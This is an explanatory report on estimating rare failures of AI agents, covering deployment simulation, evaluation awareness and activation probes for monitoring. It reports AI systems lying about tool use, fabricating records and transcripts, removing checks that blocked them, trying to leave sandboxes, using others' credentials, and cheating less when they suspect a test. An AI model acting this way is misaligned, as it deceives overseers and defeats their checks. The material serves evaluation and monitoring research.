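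In an independent test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum used real messages to chatbots that carried a toxicity label, and scored each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They explain that the forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the tested prompts, and on the test including the kinds of prompt that turn out to be worst. If one prompt in 50,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, and no line fitted to them can account for the missing kind.

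Angell and colleagues also report reliable forecasts of worst-case risk, based on their reworded requests, but their test was easier. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the other 70%, so the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. Most of the original requests also had rewordings in both groups, so the second group was unlikely to contain a kind of request missing from the first.

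Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train the model so that its scores on a small test set predict its worst scores on a larger one, and they block any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. If the approach works on larger models, developers could supply models whose failures are rarer and easier to forecast. Operators would have to rely on the developer to do this training, and criminals could undo it by retraining an open model.

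### Estimating rare failures in closed models

Most operators of the strongest models can only send prompts and read the answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RareTrap that needs nothing more. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If reaching the target means passing through levels $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$, each more extreme than the one before, then

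$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

where $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$ is the probability of reaching the second level among cases that have reached the first.

In one experiment, RareTrap estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which is usually a sign that the model has got stuck. It first sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. It then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a new prompt only if its answer also reached 878 tokens, until it had a second group of 1,000. It repeated this process to build a third and a fourth group. The longest tenth of answers reached 1,719 tokens in the second group and 8,118 in the third, and 33.5% of answers in the fourth reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.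 This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have produced about one such answer on average, and quite possibly none.

The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, but neither figure measures how often customers will see these models get stuck. The prompts came from randomly picking 40 tokens with the help of a small open model, so they are unlikely to resemble what customers write. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Using a different small model to pick the tokens changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are most useful for comparing models on the same set of random prompts. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the Clopper-Pearson interval, but the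 researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

An over-long answer does little harm beyond wasting money. It suits the method because length comes in degrees, so the program can measure which prompts are getting closer. Yang and colleagues observe that many agent failures have no such scale. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and a run that ends without a deletion may give no sign of how close it came. The security firm could build a scale for leaving scope, with levels for scanning the supplier's server, trying to log in, succeeding and changing a file. It would have to be able to restart runs from the point where they reached each level. The scale would also miss failures that skip the early levels, such as an agent deleting the client's own database without leaving scope.

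### Applying the estimates to agents

All these methods estimate behaviour on prompts from a fixed source. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model's answers. An estimate that is accurate for the original prompts can be far too low for an operator who learns from each refusal. Their largest forecasts reached only about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test.

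Every estimate also depends on the judge, since a stricter judge finds a higher failure rate in the same answers. A judge can see the whole of a written answer, but it judges an agent from a transcript of its actions, which the agent may have falsified, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. A judge that trusted such transcripts would miss some failures. More test runs would narrow the estimate's margin of error but would not correct this undercount.

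Long agent runs are a further problem for importance sampling, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor per token. If the altered version makes every token of a harmful run just 1% less probable than the original does, the weight is about 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 23,000 after 1,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first, and say that longer conversations would require simulating the user. Testing an attack would require simulating the target network and defenders who respond.

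The firm could instead count failures. To show with 95% confidence that its agent deletes the database in fewer than one overnight run in a thousand, it would need 2,995 runs without a deletion, which would take more than eight years on one copy of the network. A hundred copies would cut this to a month, provided that the agents on them couldn't reach one another the way the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

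## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Even 2,995 clean runs on a copy of the manufacturer's network would show only how the agent behaves on the copy. Developers have the same problem with every model they test, but once a model is in public use, they can count how often it misbehaves and compare the count with their forecast. OpenAI has done this for several releases.

### Replaying real conversations

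Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. These tests can show that a model fails on difficult prompts, but not how often users send such prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary conversations instead.

Suppose OpenAI is about to release a new model. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from which software has removed identifying details, and pick user messages at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or helping with a crime. If 20 out of 100,000 replies contain a lie about tool use, the researchers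 forecast the same rate after release. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list yet. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, but fixed them before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

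### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. In the paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between simulated and real rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives about 0.87.

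Predicting which behaviours will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI's older method tests each model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on the 13 occasions when the real rate of some harmful content changed by at least 1.5 times between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right on 12 of them (92%) and the older method on 7 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content, where its prompts never produced a failure in any model and so gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the older method on 16.

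A few of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show how well the simulation can work and how badly it can fail:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
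| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record, but the simulation forecast the increase almost exactly. It forecast a steep fall in the last two behaviours, but both became more common. The calculator trick was 21 times as common as forecast. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66, so luck alone would produce a result at least this good about two times in three).

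It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that much in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

Most of the large errors seem to come from the replay rather than from changes in what users ask. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, some rates still differed from the real ones, partly because the replay used different software from the public service. Without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The grader's errors are less visible. If it misses half of all lies, it will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will still look accurate.

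### What the forecasts leave out

The category closest to a cyberattack is help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave such help in 11.4 out of 100,000 replies, and the forecast was 12.0. That is accurate for ChatGPT, but the sample contains few people who would use a model to attack. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, which a careful criminal wouldn't allow. It also leaves out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and the API, the interface through which other programs use the models. People who run attacks with agents are likely to use such products, as the spies of 2025 did with Claude Code.

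The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Behaviour that rare could still occur 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages daily. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. The extreme-value method can extend a forecast to rarer failures, but only for prompts from the same source.

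Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI looks for severe acts by giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's login details, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment, and fabricated records without telling the user. A penetration tester would want to know about all four. But because the agents look for the worst cases, their findings don't measure how often such acts would occur in ordinary runs.

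Williams and colleagues tested agents separately, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a task, and an unreleased model that made them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real record and a simulated one side by side at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, the program code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

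OpenAI says that replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour that were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The replays also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release.

Attacks would be harder to simulate than office programming, because the simulator would have to predict how a server responds to something nobody has tried on it. A new model that is more skilled at attacking would also probably take a very different path from the old one, which would make the original record less useful.

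### Models that recognise a test

A simulation has to look real to the model under test as well as to the judge. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. The models rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. The paper cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found up to 83% overall and 95% for agents.

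These figures show whether models can recognise a test when asked, but they may not consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests, and that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Researchers can also look for signs of this awareness in a model's activations, which may reveal it even when the model's written output doesn't.

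Williams and colleagues compared tests with real use for GPT-5.2. The study that Infobae describes, by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI, did the same for six models. It took the models' results from a test of whether agents respect warnings and compared them with the models' behaviour in similar real work in Codex.

| What the researchers measured | In tests | In real use |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 classifies a record as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
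| GPT-5.2 writes that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Six models write that someone is testing them | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones, which is one of the best arguments for the method. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal the simulation.

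Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the common worry that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The tests matched the real cases only approximately. How often a model respected the warning depended on what it inferred the test was for. When it identified the purpose correctly, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that it had to resist malicious instructions planted in its input, this fell to 22.8%, presumably because it treated the warning as one of them.

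Other results suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on this work, used a single task, and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are more relevant to attacks. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concludes that real misuse may be more common than its tests suggest. It also offers a more reassuring explanation, that asking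 "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do so in real use too.

Some studies find that recognising a test hardly changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that someone was testing them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently because of it, which may explain why studies disagree. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by adding or subtracting a standard amount. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

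The right-hand column of the table may be the more worrying one for offensive use. Between one in 22 and almost one in four of the real Codex cases, depending on the model, contained a statement that this was a test. This mistake may be harmless in a programming agent, but an attacking agent that takes a real hospital for a practice range has one less reason to hold back. This happened with Mythos 5 in 2026, when its own reasoning led it to conclude that a real network was a simulation.

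### Refusals, retraining and real targets

A replayed conversation stops after one reply. This seems to matter little for ordinary users, since Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer replays. But an attacker learns from a refusal and tries something else. Suppose a tenth of all wordings of a request succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 5%, but someone who tries new wordings until one works and then keeps using it will soon succeed half the time. Angell and colleagues found that the differences between wordings can be much larger than this.

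Even without attackers, what users ask for changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more over the life of one model than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions rather than from users.

Operators with open weights can also remove a model's filters, alter its instructions or retrain it, and the developer's test results then no longer describe the model in use. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) tested one open model in two forms, once on its developer's own service with a filter and once on another company's computers without one. The second form also had reasoning switched off, so the comparison couldn't isolate the filter's effect. Retraining can change a model's behaviour far more than removing a filter does, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with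 insecure code showed.

There is little evidence on how agents' performance on practice ranges compares with their performance on real targets. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy range, where no defenders responded, while the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied got into none of the real systems it tried. But the models and tasks also differed, so these results don't show how much the type of target mattered. Real networks can also be easier to attack than ranges, because some still have the kind of old weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers target. Penetration testing firms could measure the difference by running the same agent on a client's network and on a copy of it, with the client's consent.

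### When fifty rehearsals beat the developer's report

A developer's report may draw on hundreds of thousands of conversations, so chance hardly affects its figures. But the users, tasks and model version may differ from the security firm's, and more conversations of the same kind wouldn't fix that. The firm's rehearsals use its own agent, instructions and copy of the network, but there are very few of them, so chance affects their results more.

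Suppose the developer reports that the agent leaves scope in 1% of runs, and the firm sees it happen in 5 of 50 rehearsals. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing five or more would be about one in 7,000. The firm should therefore trust its own estimate over the developer's, even though it is imprecise (the 95% interval is about 3% to 22%). If the agent stays in scope in all 50 rehearsals, the firm learns much less. A 1% rate would produce that result 60% of the time, but the result is also consistent with rates up to about 6%. The developer's 1% may then be the better guide, if its test resembled the firm's job. A small trial is therefore most useful for detecting common failures and showing that a developer's figure doesn't apply, but it can't confirm that a failure is rare.

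OpenAI's data give some idea of how much it helps to test on relevant material. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Old conversations with other models therefore gave worse forecasts but were still useful. Both sets consist of chats, though, and attacks differ from chats much more than chats in 2026 differ from those in 2023.

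Hardly anyone outside OpenAI has been able to check the company's internal tests. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week assessment on OpenAI's premises (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The assessment is meant to establish how well the alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The examples in the announcement don't include offensive use.

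Not every operator can run a useful trial. A military unit can't rehearse on an enemy's network, so it has to use a copy built from intelligence that may be wrong. A criminal, however, can try the agent on real victims, who suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong.

The security firm can also use OpenAI's method. Its records of past jobs include moments when an agent found login details for a supplier's server. The firm can replay such a record up to that point and have the new model write its next action 200 times, without carrying any of them out. This costs little, endangers nobody and starts from a real situation. If the model never chooses to log in, the usual 1.5% limit for 200 clean runs applies, but only to that point in that record. The replays wouldn't show how often a new agent reaches such a point, or what it would do if it got there by a route no earlier agent had taken.

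## Can a model's internal activity reveal dangerous behaviour?

The firm's replays show what the model writes next, but not what it computed before writing it. If the firm runs an open model on its own machines, it can record those computations too. For every token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) explains that most attempts to interpret activations assume that concepts such as harmfulness correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If leaving scope also corresponds to a direction, the firm might detect that the agent is about to do so before its command reaches the network.

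### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, the firm needs labelled examples, say 72 moments when an agent was about to leave scope and 72 when it was about to do something permitted. For each moment, the firm records the activations *x* from one layer of the model. The probe then gives any new activations a score:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

The direction *w* has one weight for each number in *x*, and the offset *b* shifts all the scores up or down. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which average (3, 1) before an excursion and (1, 2) before a permitted action. The firm can use the difference between the averages, (2, −1), as *w*. An offset of −2.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. If the agent's activations are then (3, 2), the score is 2·3 − 1·2 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is on the side of the excursions. Activations of (1, 1)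 score −1.5, which is on the side of the permitted actions.

Researchers often find *w* and *b* by logistic regression instead. It converts each score *s* to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 means 50% and 1.5 means 82%. A program then adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the same kind of loss that developers use to train language models, but with only two possible answers.

Last, the firm chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more excursions but also flags more permitted actions. The right choice depends on the consequences of an alarm, and the firm can change it later without retraining the probe.

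The firm's main difficulty is finding the 72 excursions, because its agent never left scope in 200 rehearsals. It could order the agent to leave scope on the copy of the network and record what happens. But the probe might then learn to recognise the order, and there would be no order when the agent strayed on its own.

### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

AI developers already use probes against cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses them to monitor Claude's internal activity while it generates responses. Google DeepMind has published more detail about its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with an attack. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to act as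 a judge, because they reuse activations that the model already computes.

The table compares a plain linear probe, the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments, and the judge:

| | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
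| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Prompts disguised with known tricks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Prompts that a model rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The plain probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.95 in one of 10,000, because the harmless text outweighs the request. The selected probe instead averages over short windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. With this approach, a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. One variant that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts, but flagged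 44% of long ordinary prompts.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also tried combining the probe with Gemini, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini handles the rest, about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. None of their techniques was very effective against attackers who adapt to the defence.

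Google's probes check the user's request, not what the model writes or does in response. Such a probe would not help keep the security firm's agent in scope, because the firm's instruction is a request to break into a network and the probe would flag every run, whether or not the agent went out of scope. Anthropic has the same difficulty with the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which may or may not use probes. It classes penetration testing as high-risk and expects to block it until it can restrict access to known users, because a legitimate attack differs from a criminal one in who carries it out and with what authorisation. The contract that gives the firm permission may not be in the prompt, and a criminal can claim to have one.

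### Ninety-nine false alarms out of a hundred

Suppose the firm does obtain a probe for excursions. It catches 95% of dangerous runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones, and one run in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million runs, 100 are dangerous and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe runs. The chance that a flagged run is really dangerous is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

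So fewer than one alarm in 100 is right, even though the probe sounds very accurate. The same probe would do much better if dangerous runs were more common:

| Dangerous runs | Alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first row is close to AISI's tests of Mythos 5, in which 21% of runs included unsanctioned actions. Nearly every alarm from the probe would have been correct in those tests. If the developer trained the model until it took such actions in only one run in 10,000, most alarms would be false, even though the probe had not got worse.

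A probe can be worth using even if about 99 in 100 of its alarms are false, as long as each alarm is quick to check. If a person needs five minutes per alarm, the firm spends just under nine hours of checking for every dangerous run it catches. That time is well spent if the run would have stopped a factory for a week. The firm can also add a slower second test before anyone checks the alarms. Suppose this test confirms 90% of the dangerous runs that the probe flags and only 2% of the safe ones. Then 30% of the remaining alarms are right, provided the two tests don't make the same mistakes. Among the runs that the probe doesn't flag, only about one in 198,000 is dangerous, a twentieth of the original risk.

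The same probe would be a poor basis for banning customers or reporting them to the police, since almost everyone it flagged would be innocent. A military unit that aborted an attack whenever the probe raised an alarm would lose one sound attack in 100. Those losses might hurt the unit more than the rare bad attack would.

These figures are based on a 1% false-alarm rate per run. If the probe checked every step instead, false alarms would add up over a long run, as the chances to leave scope do, and a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in practically every run of 1,000 steps.

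Researchers often report the AUROC, which hides this problem. It measures what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, here the chance that a harmful example scores higher than a harmless one. Even with an AUROC of 0.999, if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, about ten of the 9,999 harmless prompts will, on average, score higher than the harmful one.

### Breaking activations into concepts

A probe can only look for something that its builder thought to label. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a model's concepts without labels, including concepts that nobody had thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It first converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

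$$f = g(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The function *g* sets every value below a cut-off to zero, so most of the list is empty. Each entry in the list is a feature, and its column in the matrix $W_d$ is the direction it stands for. The autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models have dictionaries of between about 16,000 and a million features. During training, a program adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the loss:

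$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the number of active features, $\lVert f \rVert_0$. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and the dictionary has one feature for each number, using only the first feature leaves an error of 1, and using both leaves none. If λ is 0.5, the total is 1.5 with one feature and 1 with two, so the autoencoder keeps both. If λ is 2, the totals are 3 and 4, so it drops the second feature. Using fewer features makes the result easier to read, but a dropped feature may be the one that distinguishes an attack from a harmless task, even if its value is small.

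The features start out without names. To label one, researchers show a language model passages that activate the feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and ask what the active ones have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of living rooms", becomes the label. They then test the label by having a model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and comparing the predictions with the real values. The label is still a hypothesis, and many features have no clear explanation.

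The dictionary also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers, and different starts can produce different features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known failings of sparse autoencoders. If two firms trained autoencoders on the same activations, one firm's dictionary might have a feature for leaving scope that the other's lacked. So an operator who searches a dictionary for dangerous concepts and finds none can't conclude that the model has none.

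### Do features detect harm better than plain probes?

In 2025, several groups tested whether a probe built on a few features does better than a plain probe on unfamiliar examples, and the results were mostly disappointing. It should do better if features capture the concepts a model actually uses, because it would then be less likely to pick up coincidences in its training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes of Gemma 2's internal activity could detect harmful intent in prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with forms of disguise that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to write a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. A plain linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes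 based on a single autoencoder feature were clearly worse, even on the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chats closed only about half of that gap.

This is partly because the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, its performance on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

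The autoencoder's features did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. A plain probe could have learned the same shortcut and classified harmful questions as harmless. The probe's excellent score is therefore partly due to the autoencoder, which helped clean the data.

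Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same for a wider range of concepts, using 113 tasks such as recognising which headlines had made a newspaper's front page. They tested whether adding probes based on features to a choice of five standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of clean data, they chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered average performance. It brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one label was rare or when many labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language, feature-based probes often did worse than a plain probe.

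*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier version of that work. It also warns that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations more accurately isn't necessarily better at useful tasks. A third comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested methods on sets of 500 concepts. The difference between averages, as in the example with two numbers, was among the best methods for detecting the concepts, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive.

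AxBench also tested steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to alter what it writes. Sparse autoencoders did poorly there too, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test was unfair. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, the autoencoders steered almost as well as a standard form of fine-tuning. This suggests that wrong labels caused some of the earlier failures. But an operator who has labelled examples could train a plain probe on them, and the paper doesn't show that features would detect anything better than the probe would.

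The interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a more basic objection to the DeepMind experiment. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, so the result is weak evidence about whether features represent concepts well. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect data that isolate the behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, and the two are the same in nearly every case. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if simple probes can do it and autoencoders can't.

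The reply is more relevant to an operator who wants a detector today, because plain probes are cheaper and have done at least as well in most direct comparisons. None of these experiments tested whether a method can find a tendency before anyone has seen an example of it, and Marks's objection matters more for that goal.

Anthropic has since tried to do without separate labels by using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a written description and then rebuild the activations from it, according to The Decoder. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can sound plausible but misdescribe what the model computed.

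### When the behaviour is new

A probe gives a score to any set of activations, even one unlike anything in its training data. In the example with two numbers, the weights are (2, −1). If a new kind of misbehaviour moved the activations from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the score would still be −1.5, because the change is at right angles to the direction that the probe measures. The probe would not detect even a much larger change of this kind. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so they can change in many more ways without affecting the score.

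Training data greatly affected how well Google's probes detected attacks. When Kramár and colleagues trained one design only on short prompts, it missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced this to 1.3%, though training cost 22 times as much. They could fix the problem because they knew long prompts were missing, whereas an operator worried about unprecedented behaviour doesn't know what to add.

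Lie detectors have a similar weakness. A probe trained on plain statements may learn to detect the word "not" instead of falsehood. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes failed when statements changed from affirmative to negative, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. Detectors that work on one type of lie also often fail on another, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. An operator would most want a probe for those lies, since a careful reader could catch the others.

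*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes, including one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, on models playing characters who contradict the facts. The probes differ most in their training data, and some that their developers call deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies. Lying and deception aren't the same, because an agent can deceive its operator by leaving something out. Role-play also matters in offensive use, where an operator may order deception. If a client hires the firm to test whether staff fall for a false email, a lie detector could raise an alarm every time the agent writes one. The firm would need a probe that distinguishes lying to the staff from lying to the firm.

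Some dangerous runs may involve no deception or forbidden intention. An agent that mistakes the supplier's server for the client's processes the login as permitted, so its activations may look the same as those before a login that is permitted. A probe also wouldn't have warned that querying an old server could stop the production line, because the agent didn't know the two were connected.

### A warning during the run or a forecast before it

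The model's activations are available before the surrounding program carries out a command, so the program can hold back a command when the probe's score is too high until a person approves it. This can prevent harm without predicting it far in advance, but only if the warning sign appears in time and the person recognises the danger. If the sign appears only after the agent has logged in to the supplier's server, the program can still block later commands.

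Suppose the firm instead tries to forecast a run before it starts, by recording the activations after the agent has read its instructions but before it generates its first token. Apart from rounding errors, these activations are the same in every run with the same instructions, because nothing random has happened yet. A probe applied to them therefore can't distinguish the runs that will delete the database from those that won't. At best, it could estimate how many of 1,000 runs will delete it, or show that one wording of the instructions is riskier than another.

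A commenter in the discussion with Marks proposed a test of sparse autoencoders that is closer to this. Researchers could try to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read, instead of sorting prompts by a human definition of harm. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the human one, and that difference could greatly affect its behaviour. The firm could run a similar test by stopping its rehearsals after 10, 50 and 200 steps and checking how well a probe predicts the rest of each run. It would have to use a common failure, such as giving up, because it has no excursions to predict.

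Probe scores might also help with estimates of rare behaviour. RareTrap needs a measure of how close the model is to failure, and a score that rises in the steps before a deletion could serve as that measure. But the estimate would miss any deletion that happens while the score stays low.

### Who can see the activations?

Most of the strongest models are closed, and their providers don't share activations, so the security firm can't train or run probes on them. A provider can run its own probes, but it doesn't know what the firm's contract allows, and it has designed its alarms to stop misuse, not to keep an authorised test in scope.

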